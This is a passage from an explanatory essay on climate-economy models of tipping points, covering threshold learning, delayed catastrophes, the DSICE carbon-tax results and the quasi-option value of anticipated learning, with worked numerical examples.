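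Real systems also fluctuate on their own. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, studied a resource, such as a fish stock, that varies randomly and collapses if it falls below an unknown level. The planner has to track both the current stock and its lowest level so far. While the stock is above that minimum, it is in no immediate danger of collapse, and the planner learns nothing about the threshold. For warming, the equivalent is the highest temperature so far. Decades spent below it would provide no information about the threshold, even if scientists watched closely for signs of tipping.

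When the stock is at its historic minimum, there are three cases. In the first, the planner should let the stock recover and harvest only above a level that depends on that minimum. In the second, the planner should take one large harvest and then follow the same rule. In the third, no policy is exactly optimal. The planner would like to take a large harvest all at once, but only if it did not cross the threshold, which nobody can know in advance. The closest alternative is to harvest very fast to find the threshold as quickly as possible. This is better than a single large harvest because the planner notices the crossing when it happens, before the stock has fallen much further.

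### Inertia and the disappearing plateau

A planner cannot choose next year's temperature directly. In DICE, as in the real climate, the oceans take up heat slowly, so temperature keeps responding to past emissions for decades. This lag, called inertia, removes the plateau from Lemoine and Traeger's full model.

It does so in two ways. First, a tonne emitted this year barely changes next year's temperature, so it adds very little to next year's hazard, and the jump in the harm from a tonne is small. In the example above, the $50 might shrink to a dollar or two, with the rest of the tipping risk spread over later years. Second, temperature in the full model peaks only when the CO2 concentration is already falling. Holding temperature at its peak would then require emissions to rise, which is usually not worth the extra damage, so temperature peaks and declines without levelling off.

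A small jump remains. When the temperature stops rising and the immediate risk of crossing a threshold disappears, the optimal abatement rate drops and emissions rise, but the planet continues to cool. Lemoine and Traeger warn against comparing numbers between the two versions of the model because they had to calibrate them differently. The difference in the shape of the paths is more reliable.

Because of inertia, warming also continues after CO2 stabilises. Lemoine and Traeger note that this delayed warming can cross a threshold even if the concentration never rises again. A planner who wants to keep warming below some level must therefore start cutting emissions well before warming reaches it.

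Earlier models mostly left out delays in how the hazard responds. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), one type of model treats a catastrophe as certain, with only its timing unknown. In the other, the hazard responds instantly to what the planner does, so stopping the rise in the physical variable that the planner controls ends the danger. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) instead lets the hazard lag behind that variable. The chance that a catastrophe ever occurs can then be anything from 0 to 1, and Crépin and Nævdal find that the best policy can depend on the path the system took to its present state. Their planner still notices a crossing as soon as it happens.

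### When nobody notices the crossing

The Greenland ice sheet could take thousands of years to disappear after the world passed its threshold, so we can't safely assume that we would notice the crossing at once. Liski and Salanié (2026) drop that assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In their model, exceeding an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe but never the trigger. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who can turn back towards the shore after the first crack and before the ice gives way, except that the planner doesn't hear the crack.

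The absence of a catastrophe now has two explanations. Either the threshold is still ahead, or the world has already crossed it and the consequences have not arrived. Liski and Salanié call the probability of the latter the legacy of the past:

legacy = 1 − (1 − F)/p,

where F is the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest level reached so far, and p is the probability, judged from the beginning, that no catastrophe would have occurred by now. If a crossing is visible at once, p equals 1 − F and the legacy is zero. Delay makes p larger than 1 − F, because the world can get this far without a catastrophe even if it has already crossed the threshold.

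If the prior is again uniform from 1.5 °C to 4.0 °C and a triggered catastrophe has a constant 2% chance per year of occurring, the average delay is 50 years. If the world then warms from 1.5 °C to 3.0 °C at 0.2 °C per decade and nothing has happened by the time it reaches 3.0 °C, the legacy is about 44%. At half that speed, the legacy is about 32%, because more of the catastrophes triggered early would have occurred by then. In either case, a planner who assumed instant detection would think 3.0 °C was safe.

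As time passes without a catastrophe, the planner gradually gains the reassurance that safe passage gives at once in the simpler models. If the faster-warming world then stays at 3.0 °C, its legacy falls to about 22% after 50 years and 10% after 100. Unlike in the earlier example, the pace of warming and any pauses now matter, because they affect how much the planner knows on reaching a given temperature, though not where the threshold is.

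### When delay favours restraint

If there may already be a catastrophe on its way, the planner has two reasons to limit the stock of CO2. One is to avoid triggering a catastrophe, if that has not happened yet. The other is to reduce the damage from a catastrophe that is already coming. Liski and Salanié combine the two in a condition for when to stop adding to the stock:

gain from a little more = w × [(1 − legacy) × h × D + legacy × D′].

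The gain is net of ordinary climate damage. D is the loss if the catastrophe strikes at the current stock, D′ is how much that loss grows with each extra unit of stock, and h is the hazard per unit. The weight w is the yearly chance that a triggered catastrophe occurs, divided by the sum of that chance and the discount rate. With a 2% chance and a 3% discount rate, w is 0.4, so the delay reduces the present weight of a catastrophe to 40% of what it would be with no delay. By itself, this is a reason for less restraint.

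The effect of a higher legacy depends on whether h × D or D′ is larger. If the loss is large but hardly depends on the stock when the catastrophe strikes, h × D is larger. A planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably coming anyway then has less to lose by going further, and little to gain by holding back. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and show that it can be the optimal response. In their pandemic example, where the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system, a planner who puts a high weight on economic activity would stop at an infection level of 50 if no breakdown was pending, but would go up to 110 if one was certain to come. In a simple carbon-budget version, a high enough legacy makes it optimal to emit at the maximum rate forever, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

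The result reverses if the loss rises steeply with the stock. The planner then cuts the stock below its record level to limit the damage in case a catastrophe is already on its way. Below the record, the planner takes no new risks, and the legacy falls as time passes without a catastrophe. Eventually the planner is confident enough to let the stock rise again. If the old record was below the level at which the planner would have stopped with no legacy, exploration resumes and the stock rises past the record to that level. If the record was already higher, the stock returns to it and stops there. A higher legacy makes the initial cut deeper or longer but does not change where the stock ends up.

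In the carbon-budget version, a high legacy is a reason to emit more if the gain from emitting a tonne exceeds w times the extra loss that the tonne would cause in a catastrophe. Suppose the gain is $100 and the extra loss is $200. With an average delay of 50 years, w is 0.4 and the weighted loss is $80, so a high legacy is a reason to emit more. With an average delay of 10 years, w is about 0.77 and the weighted loss is $154, so a high legacy is a reason to take carbon out of the air for a while. A long delay therefore makes past emissions harder to judge and preparing for their consequences less worthwhile.

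In Liski and Salanié's stylised climate model, the catastrophe multiplies the share of output lost per unit of CO2. Either case is possible in this model, and fatalism applies when the hazard is high enough. They do not say which case describes the actual climate, but they suggest that larger climate-economy models could measure the legacy of past emissions.

They assume that the hazard never falls as the stock rises, which excludes the fat-tailed prior in the table above. They also assume that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to occur in any year, so even the first decade without one is evidence that none has been triggered. For an ice sheet that could not visibly collapse for a century, a decade without collapse would provide no such evidence, and the legacy would stay high for much longer.

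They also assume that a triggered catastrophe cannot be stopped and that lowering the stock does not slow its arrival. But in simulations by Bochow and colleagues, most of the Greenland ice survived a temporary crossing of the threshold if warming fell back below 1.5 °C within a few centuries. Where a catastrophe can be stopped this way, a legacy is a reason to cool the planet during the delay, and a long delay strengthens the case for restraint because it leaves more time to act.

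Detection may also be possible but imperfect. *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, by Tankov and De Angelis, presents a model in which the remaining carbon budget is unknown and measurement noise makes it hard to tell whether the climate has tipped. The optimal policy alternates between strong and weak emissions cuts, depending on how likely people think it is that the world has crossed the threshold. This resembles the stopping and resuming in Liski and Salanié's model, but there the planner's suspicion fades simply because time passes without a catastrophe. The periods of weak cuts also reflect an assumption that people are reluctant to cut emissions before a tipping point occurs. A planner willing to pay in advance to avoid tipping might have less reason to switch back and forth.

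## Tipping as a chance event: the DSICE models

Most of the models described so far give the climate a fixed threshold that the planner cannot see. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) instead treats tipping as a chance event that can happen in any year once the world is warm enough, and that becomes more likely with each further degree. Its model, DSICE (Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy), keeps the structure of the 2007 version of DICE, but runs in steps of one year instead of ten and adds chance events to the climate and the economy. DSICE can therefore show how much early abatement the risk of tipping justifies when there is no threshold to locate.

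### The yearly odds

In DSICE, the chance that the climate tips in a given year is

h = 1 − exp(−λ × (T − 1)),

where T is that year's warming in °C since 1900 and λ sets how fast the danger grows. At 1 °C or below, the chance is zero. The main runs use λ = 0.0035, so the chance is about 0.35% a year at 2 °C and 0.7% a year at 3 °C.

The planner in DSICE values next year's world much as in Lemoine and Traeger's model, by combining the value of a world that has not tipped with the value of one that has. The main difference is that the hazard, h, depends on how warm the world already is, rather than on how far the temperature is about to rise above its previous maximum.

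Tipping permanently removes a share of the world's output, on top of DICE's ordinary climate damage. When it begins, the final loss is drawn at random from 2.3%, 5% and 7.7%, with equal odds. A fifth of the loss arrives at once, and the rest follows in four steps. Each of these has about an 8% chance of happening in any year, so the process takes 50 years on average. Cooling the planet neither reverses nor slows it.

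### How expert opinion sets the odds

Nobody can measure λ directly, so modellers infer it from surveys of climate scientists. The most important survey is *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), by Elmar Kriegler and colleagues. They asked 43 scientists how likely five events were under three ranges of warming up to 2200. The events were the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the death of much of the Amazon rainforest, a reorganisation of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, and a stronger El Niño cycle. From the answers, they conservatively calculated that the chance of triggering at least one event was at least 16% with 2–4 °C of warming after 2000, and at least 56% with more than 4 °C.

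Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013) report in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change* that the scientists' estimates for Greenland, West Antarctica and the Amazon each spanned roughly 80 percentage points for 2–4 °C of warming. They argue that this disagreement doesn't prevent the analysis, because policymakers must act on their current beliefs, however imprecise.

Cai and colleagues (2015) averaged expert probabilities of tipping for eight parts of the climate system, using a summary by Tim Lenton that draws on Kriegler's survey and others. The average was a 50% chance of tipping by 2100 if the world warms by 4 °C over the century. To convert this to yearly odds, they assumed that the experts had steady warming in mind. Warming then averages 2 °C over the hundred years, so the yearly hazards add up to 200λ and the chance of no tipping is exp(−200λ). Setting that to 50% gives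 λ = 0.0035.

The implied λ varies with the amount of warming, from about 0.0027 for the average expert's 12.5% chance at 1 °C to about 0.0046 for the 75% chance at 6 °C. A single λ of 0.0035 gives chances of 16% and 65% instead, so the model overstates the danger of mild warming and understates the danger of severe warming relative to the experts' estimates.

### Step risk and state risk

An expert who gives a 50% chance of tipping by 2100 might mean either that there is a fixed threshold with an even chance of being crossed by then, or that a warmer climate could tip in any year. The surveys record only the total probability, so the modeller decides which meaning to use.

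The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes step risk, which one runs once in moving to a new level, from state risk, which accumulates with the time spent at a level. A mountaineer faces a step risk when crossing a snow bridge and a state risk when camping under an avalanche-prone slope. Lemoine and Traeger's threshold is a step risk, and the yearly odds of tipping in DSICE are a state risk.

The table shows the probability of tipping by three dates if the world warms by 2 °C over 50 years and temperatures then stay constant. It compares two interpretations of the same expert's answer, a 50% chance of tipping for 4 °C of warming over a century.

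| Reading of the expert's answer | When warming stops | 50 years later | 200 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, equally likely anywhere in the 4 °C | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Yearly odds that rise with temperature | 16% | 41% | 79% |

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the risk of tipping ends when warming stops. In DSICE, stopping warming only keeps the yearly probability of tipping from rising, and that probability falls to zero only if the world cools back to 1 °C. Cooling therefore lowers the risk in DSICE but not in a model with a fixed threshold, and DSICE has no safe temperature above 1 °C.

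Abatement in DSICE mainly delays tipping. Cai and colleagues describe the resulting policy as "delay-focused", in contrast to one that aims to prevent a catastrophe altogether. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, calculate that the extra carbon tax in their main case postpones the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234. Across their runs, each extra dollar of tax per tonne of carbon is associated with about one more year of delay.

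The choice between step risk and state risk depends partly on the physical climate. In 2013, Cai and colleagues rejected learning by safe passage because they thought tipping could still happen later without further warming, or even during cooling. Lontzek and colleagues add that natural variability could tip the climate at a range of temperatures even if scientists knew the tipping point precisely. However, a part of the climate with a definite threshold, such as the ice sheet in Petrini and colleagues' simulations, doesn't become more likely to tip every year just because the world is warm.

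The real climate may well have a fixed threshold that natural fluctuations can push it across. Holding the temperature steady would then leave some risk, but the estimated risk would shrink with every year without tipping, because each such year would be evidence that the threshold is not close. The hazard in DSICE does not shrink this way.

### What the planner never finds out

The planner in DSICE does not learn about the danger of tipping. Its decisions depend on the date and nine quantities: capital, carbon in the atmosphere and in two layers of the ocean, the temperatures of the air and the ocean, two measures of productivity, and how far tipping has progressed. None of these is a belief about λ, and none records the highest temperature so far. If the world spends fifty years at 2 °C without tipping, the chance of tipping the next year is still 0.35%. Cai and colleagues write that the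 decision maker has "full information" about the probabilities that govern tipping.

The planner learns that tipping has begun, and how large the final loss will be, only at the moment of tipping, when it is too late to prevent it. No run compares a planner who expects to learn more about the danger beforehand with one who doesn't. DSICE therefore supports early abatement as a response to risk, but it provides no evidence on whether expecting to learn raises today's tax.

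Cai and colleagues solve the model with tipping for 2,430 combinations of parameters, including values of λ from 0.0025 to 0.0045. But in each run the planner is certain of that run's λ, so the range reflects the modeller's uncertainty about λ. In 2013, Cai and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier studies, which ran a deterministic model many times with different parameters.

A planner who was unsure about λ would learn very slowly. The chance of fifty years at 2 °C without tipping is 88% if λ is 0.0025 and 80% if it is 0.0045. A planner who initially thought these values equally likely would, after those fifty years, lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 47%. Learning by safe passage is much faster, so how much a planner can learn from the absence of tipping depends on whether the danger is a step risk or a state risk.

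### Separating two kinds of aversion

Standard DICE uses a single number for both dislike of risk and dislike of consumption that is uneven over time, such as being poor now and rich later. Financial markets suggest that these attitudes differ in strength, because investors demand much higher returns for holding risky shares than the single number can explain.

Preferences that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989 separate the two. A planner with these preferences first replaces the uncertain future with a certain one that would be equally good:

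certain equivalent = [expected value of U^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)),

where U is next year's welfare and γ is aversion to risk. If U is equally likely to be 80 or 100, the average is 90. The certain equivalent is 88.9 when γ is 2, and 85.2 when γ is 10. The planner then weighs the certain equivalent against consumption today. A second number, ψ, measures how willing the planner is to accept uneven consumption over time. Economists call it the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.

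The 2007 version of DICE is equivalent to setting ψ = 0.5. Cai and colleagues use ψ = 1.5 and γ = 10 in their main runs, based on research into asset prices. They note that other studies have found values of ψ below 1.

The change in ψ matters for climate policy even without risk, because it changes how much the planner cares about the distant future. In a growing economy, future people will be richer, so spending now on their behalf makes consumption more uneven. Under economists' standard formula, the discount rate without risk is about 1.5% plus the growth rate of consumption per person divided by ψ. With growth of 1.3% a year, that is 4.1% for ψ = 0.5 and 2.4% for ψ = 1.5. It is then worth paying about $1.70 today to prevent a $100 loss a century from now at the higher rate, and about $9.40 at the lower rate.

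Epstein–Zin preferences can also make a planner value early information even when it would change no decision. The DSICE planner has this preference at the main values of ψ and γ. If a modeller added learning to DSICE, an increase in the planner's welfare would therefore not show that learning had changed the best policy today.

### Where the fivefold increase comes from

The 2015 paper is best known for finding that the possibility of tipping raises the social cost of carbon in 2005 fivefold, from $38 to $189 per tonne of carbon. The DSICE studies mostly give prices per tonne of carbon, not CO2. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2, so these figures are about $10 and $52 per tonne of CO2. The possibility of tipping also more than doubles the share of emissions that the planner abates throughout the century, and warming peaks at around 2 °C before 2100. The planner does this despite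 a 75% chance that tipping will not begin before 2150.

The two runs differ in preferences as well as tipping, because the $38 run uses those from DICE. Other results from the same paper separate the effects of preferences and tipping. All the runs in this table leave out uncertainty about economic growth.

| Tipping | ψ | γ | Social cost of carbon in 2005, per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
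| Impossible | 0.5 | no effect | $37 |
| Impossible | 1.5 | no effect | $94 |
| Possible | 0.5 | 10 | $52 |
| Possible | 1.5 | 0.5 | $171 |
| Possible | 1.5 | 10 | $189 |

Raising ψ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the social cost of carbon by about 2.5, even without tipping. Adding the risk of tipping then doubles it. With ψ at 0.5, its value in DICE, the same risk adds only about 40%. Strong risk aversion accounts for only $18 of the $189.

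Adding tipping also roughly doubles the social cost of carbon when economic growth is uncertain, from $61 to $125 with the main preferences. Cai and colleagues present $125 as the result for their full model, which includes both kinds of risk. They also find that the social cost of carbon varies widely as the economy changes, and in the full model it could be anywhere from about $100 to $1,700 in 2100.

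Aversion to risk matters much more when the possible loss is large and uncertain. In the 2013 paper, Cai and colleagues studied a disaster that would permanently remove 20% of output on average but has about a 3% chance of happening by 2100. With ψ = 0.5 and risk aversion γ = 15, the tax in 2005 is $201 per tonne of carbon if the planner knows the loss would be exactly 20%. If the loss is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the tax is $521. Lowering γ to 2 in the uncertain case reduces the tax to $67.

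In 2015, Cai and colleagues suggested that such differences show how far research into the damage from tipping could lower the social cost of carbon. In their full model, the social cost is $125 when the final loss is uncertain and $116 when the planner knows that it will be 5%. However, research might show that the loss will be 7.7%, which would raise the social cost. The comparison is also between two planners who know different things today, so it doesn't show what a planner should do now if the size of the loss is expected to be learned only later.

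### Cautious assumptions and several tipping points

Lontzek, Lenton and colleagues kept DICE's discounting and chose cautious values for the risk. They took the yearly probability of tipping, 0.25% per degree of warming, directly from Kriegler's survey. In their main case, tipping removes 10% of output, and the loss takes 50 years to develop. The chance that tipping has begun is about 2.5% by 2050, 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. This risk raises the optimal carbon tax in 2005 by about 50%, from $36.70 to $55.60 per tonne of carbon. For a fast, severe tipping event, the tax more than triples.

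The 50% increase is fairly close to the 35% to 40% that Lemoine and Traeger found for their strongest tipping points. Models that represent tipping differently can therefore give similar near-term taxes when they use DICE's assumptions about how to value the future, although the losses in the two models are not directly comparable.

The models differ more in how the extra tax changes over time. In Lontzek and colleagues' main case, it grows by 0.8% a year, about half as fast as the tax without tipping, so it falls from about half of that tax in 2005 to roughly a quarter in 2100. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, where the threshold is unknown, the extra tax keeps growing as a share of the ordinary tax until at least the middle of the century. A DSICE planner therefore does relatively more at the start, while Lemoine and Traeger's planner raises the tax more steeply.

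Lontzek and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing abatement to insurance. Abatement raises expected output and also makes output less variable, so it is worth more than its expected return. They conclude that planners should discount the damage from tipping at a low rate. A later draft, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017), reaches the same conclusion for a different reason, that a permanent loss has little connection with short-run swings in consumption.

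The slow growth of the extra tax is probably also due in part to how the modellers turned expert opinion into a formula for the tipping hazard. In DSICE, each further tenth of a degree above 1 °C adds almost the same amount to the yearly odds of tipping, whereas with Lemoine and Traeger's uniform prior, each is more dangerous than the last.

*Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost-benefit assessment of climate policies* (2015), by Cai, Judd, Lenton, Lontzek and Daiju Narita, adds a kind of harm that the basic model leaves out. It considers losses of things people don't buy in markets, such as the benefits of healthy ecosystems. A tipping event that destroys 5% of these, with a 5% yearly chance at 4 °C of warming, raises the optimal tax by two-thirds. If it also destroys 5% of market goods, the tax more than triples. This yearly chance is about five times that in the main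 DSICE runs at the same temperature, so the results illustrate the possible effect of non-market damage more than they reflect what experts expect.

In *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), Cai, Lenton and Lontzek model all five events from Kriegler's survey and let each change the odds of the others. The social cost of carbon rises nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2. Like the fivefold increase, this one reflects both the risk of tipping and a change in the planner's preferences. The best policy ends emissions by mid-century and keeps warming below 1.5 °C.

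The interactions also change how the optimal tax responds to a tipping event. With a single tipping point, the tax drops as soon as tipping begins, because the planner can no longer prevent it. With several, one event can make the others so much more likely that the tax jumps instead. The final version of the main DSICE study (Cai and Lontzek, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2019) again concludes that both economic and climate risks substantially affect the social cost of carbon.

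### The dispute over instantaneous tipping

The DSICE modellers object to models in which tipping takes full effect at once. Lontzek and colleagues call it "scientifically questionable" to assume, as Lemoine and Traeger do, that climate sensitivity jumps or carbon sinks weaken instantly. Lenton and colleagues estimated in 2008 that Arctic summer sea ice could disappear in about 10 years once it tipped, and that the Amazon could die back in about 50. For the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, they estimated more than 300 years.

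The speed of tipping has a large effect on the carbon tax. In the 2013 paper, Cai and colleagues compared different speeds for a permanent loss of 10% of output, with ψ = 0.5 and γ = 10. The tax in 2005 is $37 per tonne of carbon without tipping and $135 if the loss arrives within a year. It is about $86 if the loss takes 50 years on average, although another passage in the paper implies $101, and about $57 if the loss takes 200 years. Models that assume an immediate loss therefore overstate the tax when the loss is gradual.

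This criticism applies only partly to Lemoine and Traeger. In their model, tipping changes the climate's behaviour at once, but the damage builds up as extra CO2 accumulates and the oceans slowly warm. In 2015, Cai and colleagues incorrectly cited the model as one in which all the impacts of tipping arrive immediately, though Lontzek and colleagues acknowledge that the damage is gradual. A gradual change in the feedbacks would delay the damage further and probably lower the tax, but by less than in the comparison above between a slow loss and an immediate one.

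DSICE also simplifies what happens after tipping: the loss grows to its final size whatever the planner does. In Lemoine and Traeger's model and in Bochow and colleagues' simulations of Greenland, acting after the threshold is crossed can still limit the harm.

In DSICE, the loss from tipping unfolds over decades, but the planner knows in the first year that tipping has begun. A fifth of the final loss arrives at once, and the planner immediately learns how large the rest will be. However slowly the damage unfolds, DSICE therefore cannot capture the problem Liski and Salanié studied, in which a catastrophe may already be on its way without anyone knowing.

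## When expecting to learn justifies cutting emissions earlier

Learning by safe passage gives a planner no reason to change a good plan before the crossing. The argument for cutting emissions sooner because better knowledge is coming therefore applies only to a planner who expects outside information from research or monitoring.

### The premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

- Crossing the threshold is irreversible, so information that arrives afterwards can't undo the loss.
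- Information about the threshold arrives before the world crosses it.
- Strong early abatement keeps the world cool enough that the planner can still avoid crossing when the information arrives.
- Catching up later, after weak early abatement, is impossible or very expensive.

If all four conditions hold, early abatement lets the planner stay below the threshold if it turns out to be close and relax the cuts if it doesn't. This choice is worth less to a planner who expects no information and would have to decide without knowing whether the threshold is close.

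The argument weakens if any premise fails. If crossing a threshold were reversible, the planner could let the world warm and undo any crossing. If the only evidence came from warming without crossing a threshold, there would be no news to prepare for. If making up for delayed cuts were cheap, the planner could save money now and act after learning more.

### An idea from land conservation

The reasoning comes from a 1974 paper in which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be in its natural state. Development was irreversible, but land left alone could still be developed later.

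Suppose that flooding a valley for a reservoir is worth 10 if work starts now and 9 if it starts next year. Left wild, the valley is worth either 0 or 18, with even odds. If its owner will never learn which, flooding it now is best, because flooding it next year is worth 9 and keeping it wild is worth 9 on average. If a survey will reveal the valley's value within a year, waiting is best, because the owner can then flood the valley if it is worth nothing and keep it otherwise, for an average of 13.5.

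The survey therefore adds 4.5 to the value of waiting. Economists call this added value the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Claude Henry, writing in the same year as Arrow and Fisher, called the resulting bias towards caution the irreversibility effect.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. If the owner could learn the valley's value only by flooding it, waiting would bring no information. The climate argument also depends on independent learning.

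### Abatement is also hard to undo

In the valley example only one of the two actions is irreversible, but in climate policy both are. CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and the money spent building a wind farm can't be fully recovered. The OECD makes the second point about equipment that has only one use, and notes that economists often cite fishing fleets as an example.

Economists who study business investment use the same logic to argue for waiting. A firm that can't recover the cost of a factory has a reason to delay building until it knows more about demand. The best-known account is a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) examines how their option value relates to the one he and Arrow had described.

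Future learning is therefore a reason to postpone emissions and a reason to postpone abatement. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims and Finnoff (2016) write that the sunk cost of policy often outweighs irreversible environmental damage. They revisit that result for a tipping point, where the damage may be large enough to outweigh the sunk cost.

### A worked example

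A hypothetical planner faces a threshold that is equally likely to be low or too high for warming to reach. The planner first chooses strong abatement, which costs 3, or weak abatement, which costs 1. After strong abatement, the planner can later pay 8 to keep warming below the low threshold. Assume for now that this is impossible after weak abatement. Crossing the threshold causes damage of 18.

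Without learning, the planner has to decide whether to hold the line before knowing if it is necessary. Strong abatement followed by holding the line costs 3 + 8 = 11. Weak abatement costs 1 and carries an even chance of the damage, for an expected cost of 1 + 9 = 10, so it is the better choice.

Now suppose that research will reveal, between the two decisions, whether the threshold is low. After strong abatement, the planner will keep holding emissions down only if it is, so the average cost is 3 + 4 = 7. Weak abatement still costs 10, because the information arrives too late to use. Strong abatement is now better only because the planner expects to learn.

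The result depends on the numbers assumed. The table shows what happens if the damage is 30 instead of 18, and if the planner can pay 11 to catch up after weak abatement.

| Damage | Catching up after weak abatement | Best first step without learning | Best first step with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Impossible | Weak (10 against 11) | Strong (7 against 10) |
| 30 | Impossible | Strong (11 against 16) | Strong (7 against 16) |
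| 30 | Costs 11 | Strong (11 against 12) | Weak (6.5 against 7) |
| 18 | Costs 11 | Weak (10 against 11) | Weak (6.5 against 7) |

Expecting to learn leads to stronger early abatement in one case, weaker early abatement in another, and no change in the other two.

When the damage is 30 and catching up is possible, a planner who will never learn stays below the possible threshold whether or not they abate early. Spending an extra 2 on early abatement is then worthwhile because it saves 3 later. A planner who will learn expects to stay below the threshold only half the time, so the extra 2 saves only 1.5 on average. In this case, early abatement is the sunk cost that the planner might regret.

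### When learning changes the first step

If catching up is impossible, the planner's choice depends on four quantities: the probability p that the threshold is low, the extra cost e of strong early abatement, the cost H of holding the line and the damage D. Strong abatement is better without learning if e + H < pD, and better with learning if e + pH < pD. Expecting to learn therefore leads to stronger early abatement only if

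e + pH < pD < e + H.

With the numbers above, expecting to learn justifies cutting emissions earlier when the damage is between 12 and 20. Below 12, the threshold isn't worth avoiding even with good information. Above 20, the planner would avoid it even without information. The range is wider when staying below the threshold is expensive and probably unnecessary, because information then saves the most money.

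When catching up is possible, learning favours strong abatement only if catching up costs more than 12. At a cost of 11, weak abatement followed by catching up later is cheaper on average.

Expecting to learn can justify strong abatement even if the information might not arrive. With damage of 18 and no way to catch up, strong abatement costs 11 if no information comes and 7 if it does. Weak abatement costs 10 either way. Strong abatement is therefore better if the information has more than a one-in-four chance of arriving in time.

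Larry Epstein gave a general version of this reasoning in 1980. He showed that the direction of the effect depends on how the value of the first step curves as the planner's probabilities change. In the example, that value is how much strong early abatement saves later.

Suppose the damage is 18 and catching up is impossible. If the planner will never learn, the probability of a low threshold stays at 50% and strong abatement saves 9 − 8 = 1 later. If the planner will learn, the probability moves to either 0, where the saving is 0, or 100%, where it is 10, for an average of 5. Learning raises the average because the saving is zero at low probabilities and climbs steeply at high ones. If the damage is 30 and catching up costs 11, the saving levels off at 3, because the planner never has to pay more than the cost of catching up. Learning then lowers the average saving from 3 to 1.5.

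### How Lorenz and his co-authors tested it

In *Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, Lorenz (2011) describes how he, Matthias Schmidt, Hermann Held and Elmar Kriegler tested the argument in a full climate–economy model. Kriegler also led the expert survey that DSICE draws on.

Their model, MIND (the Model of Investment and Technological Development), has the same basic loop as DICE but treats energy in more detail. Production requires energy as well as labour and capital, and the energy comes from fossil fuels or renewables. The planner decides how much to invest in fossil fuels, renewables, ordinary capital, and research that makes labour or energy more productive. Renewable energy gets cheaper as the world builds more of it. Early decisions therefore affect later options in more ways than in DICE.

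The planner learns the true value of something uncertain all at once, on a set date. The model computes a separate path for each possible value, but the paths must be identical until that date because the planner can't act on information that hasn't arrived. In the run without learning, the planner's beliefs don't change on that date, so a single path has to serve for every possible value. The anticipation effect is the difference in emissions between the two runs before the learning date.

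They also consider a planner who doesn't expect the news but reacts to it when it comes. This splits the benefit of learning into two parts:

value of information = gain from reacting to the news + gain from having prepared for it.

They call the second part the expected value of anticipation. In the first row of the table above, information saves 3, all of it from preparation, because a planner who had chosen weak abatement could not use the information. In the second row, information saves 4, none of it from preparation, because the planner would have chosen strong abatement anyway. In the third row, information saves 4.5, but only 0.5 of that comes from preparation, so the planner gains little by abating less in advance.

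### Almost no effect without a threshold

Lorenz and his co-authors first let the planner learn about climate sensitivity and the smooth damage from warming, with no threshold. The table gives the value of information as an equivalent permanent rise in consumption. The last column shows how much of that value comes from preparation when learning occurs between 2030 and 2070.

| What the planner learns | Value if learned in 2030 | Value if learned in 2070 | Share from preparation |
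|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 0.006% | 0.002% | 0.004% to 0.2% |
| Damage from warming | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| Both | 0.45% | 0.22% | 0.02% to 0.3% |

In the model, the benefit of climate policy compared with doing nothing is about 0.14% of consumption when damage is uncertain, and learning about the damage in 2030 increases that benefit by almost two-thirds. The planner gets nearly all of this increase by reacting after the news. Preparing in advance adds almost nothing, and emissions before 2030 hardly change.

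Without a threshold, a few decades of slightly higher emissions don't remove any option and only make each later target a little more expensive. Lorenz and his co-authors note that several earlier studies with other models also found that future learning has little effect on near-term emissions.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the 8% rise in the carbon tax that Lemoine and Rudik found. Raising a low tax by 8% changes emissions only slightly, and a planner already close to the best policy gains very little from a small improvement.

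### A narrow window

The results changed when Lorenz and his co-authors added an irreversible threshold. The planner knows the threshold temperature but not how harmful crossing it would be. Crossing it either does nothing or permanently removes a fixed share of output, which they set at 5%, 10% or 20% in different runs. They adjusted the odds to keep the expected loss at 1.5% of output, in line with an estimate for a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, so a 10% loss has a probability of about 15%.

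A harmless threshold is much the same to the planner as one that is out of reach, so the problem resembles the worked example. If the threshold lies between 2.0 °C and 2.3 °C, a planner who will never learn whether it is harmful crosses it, because avoiding it costs more than the expected loss. A planner who knew it was harmful would stay below it. In this situation, expecting to learn might justify earlier cuts, depending on when the planner would find out.

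A planner who expects to learn about the threshold early will still have time to avoid it afterwards, so this planner emits slightly more in the meantime than one who will never learn.

If information about the threshold arrives somewhat later, the planner cuts emissions in advance. For the earlier of these arrival dates, the cuts only make it cheaper to avoid crossing a harmful threshold, but for later dates, avoiding it would be physically impossible without them.

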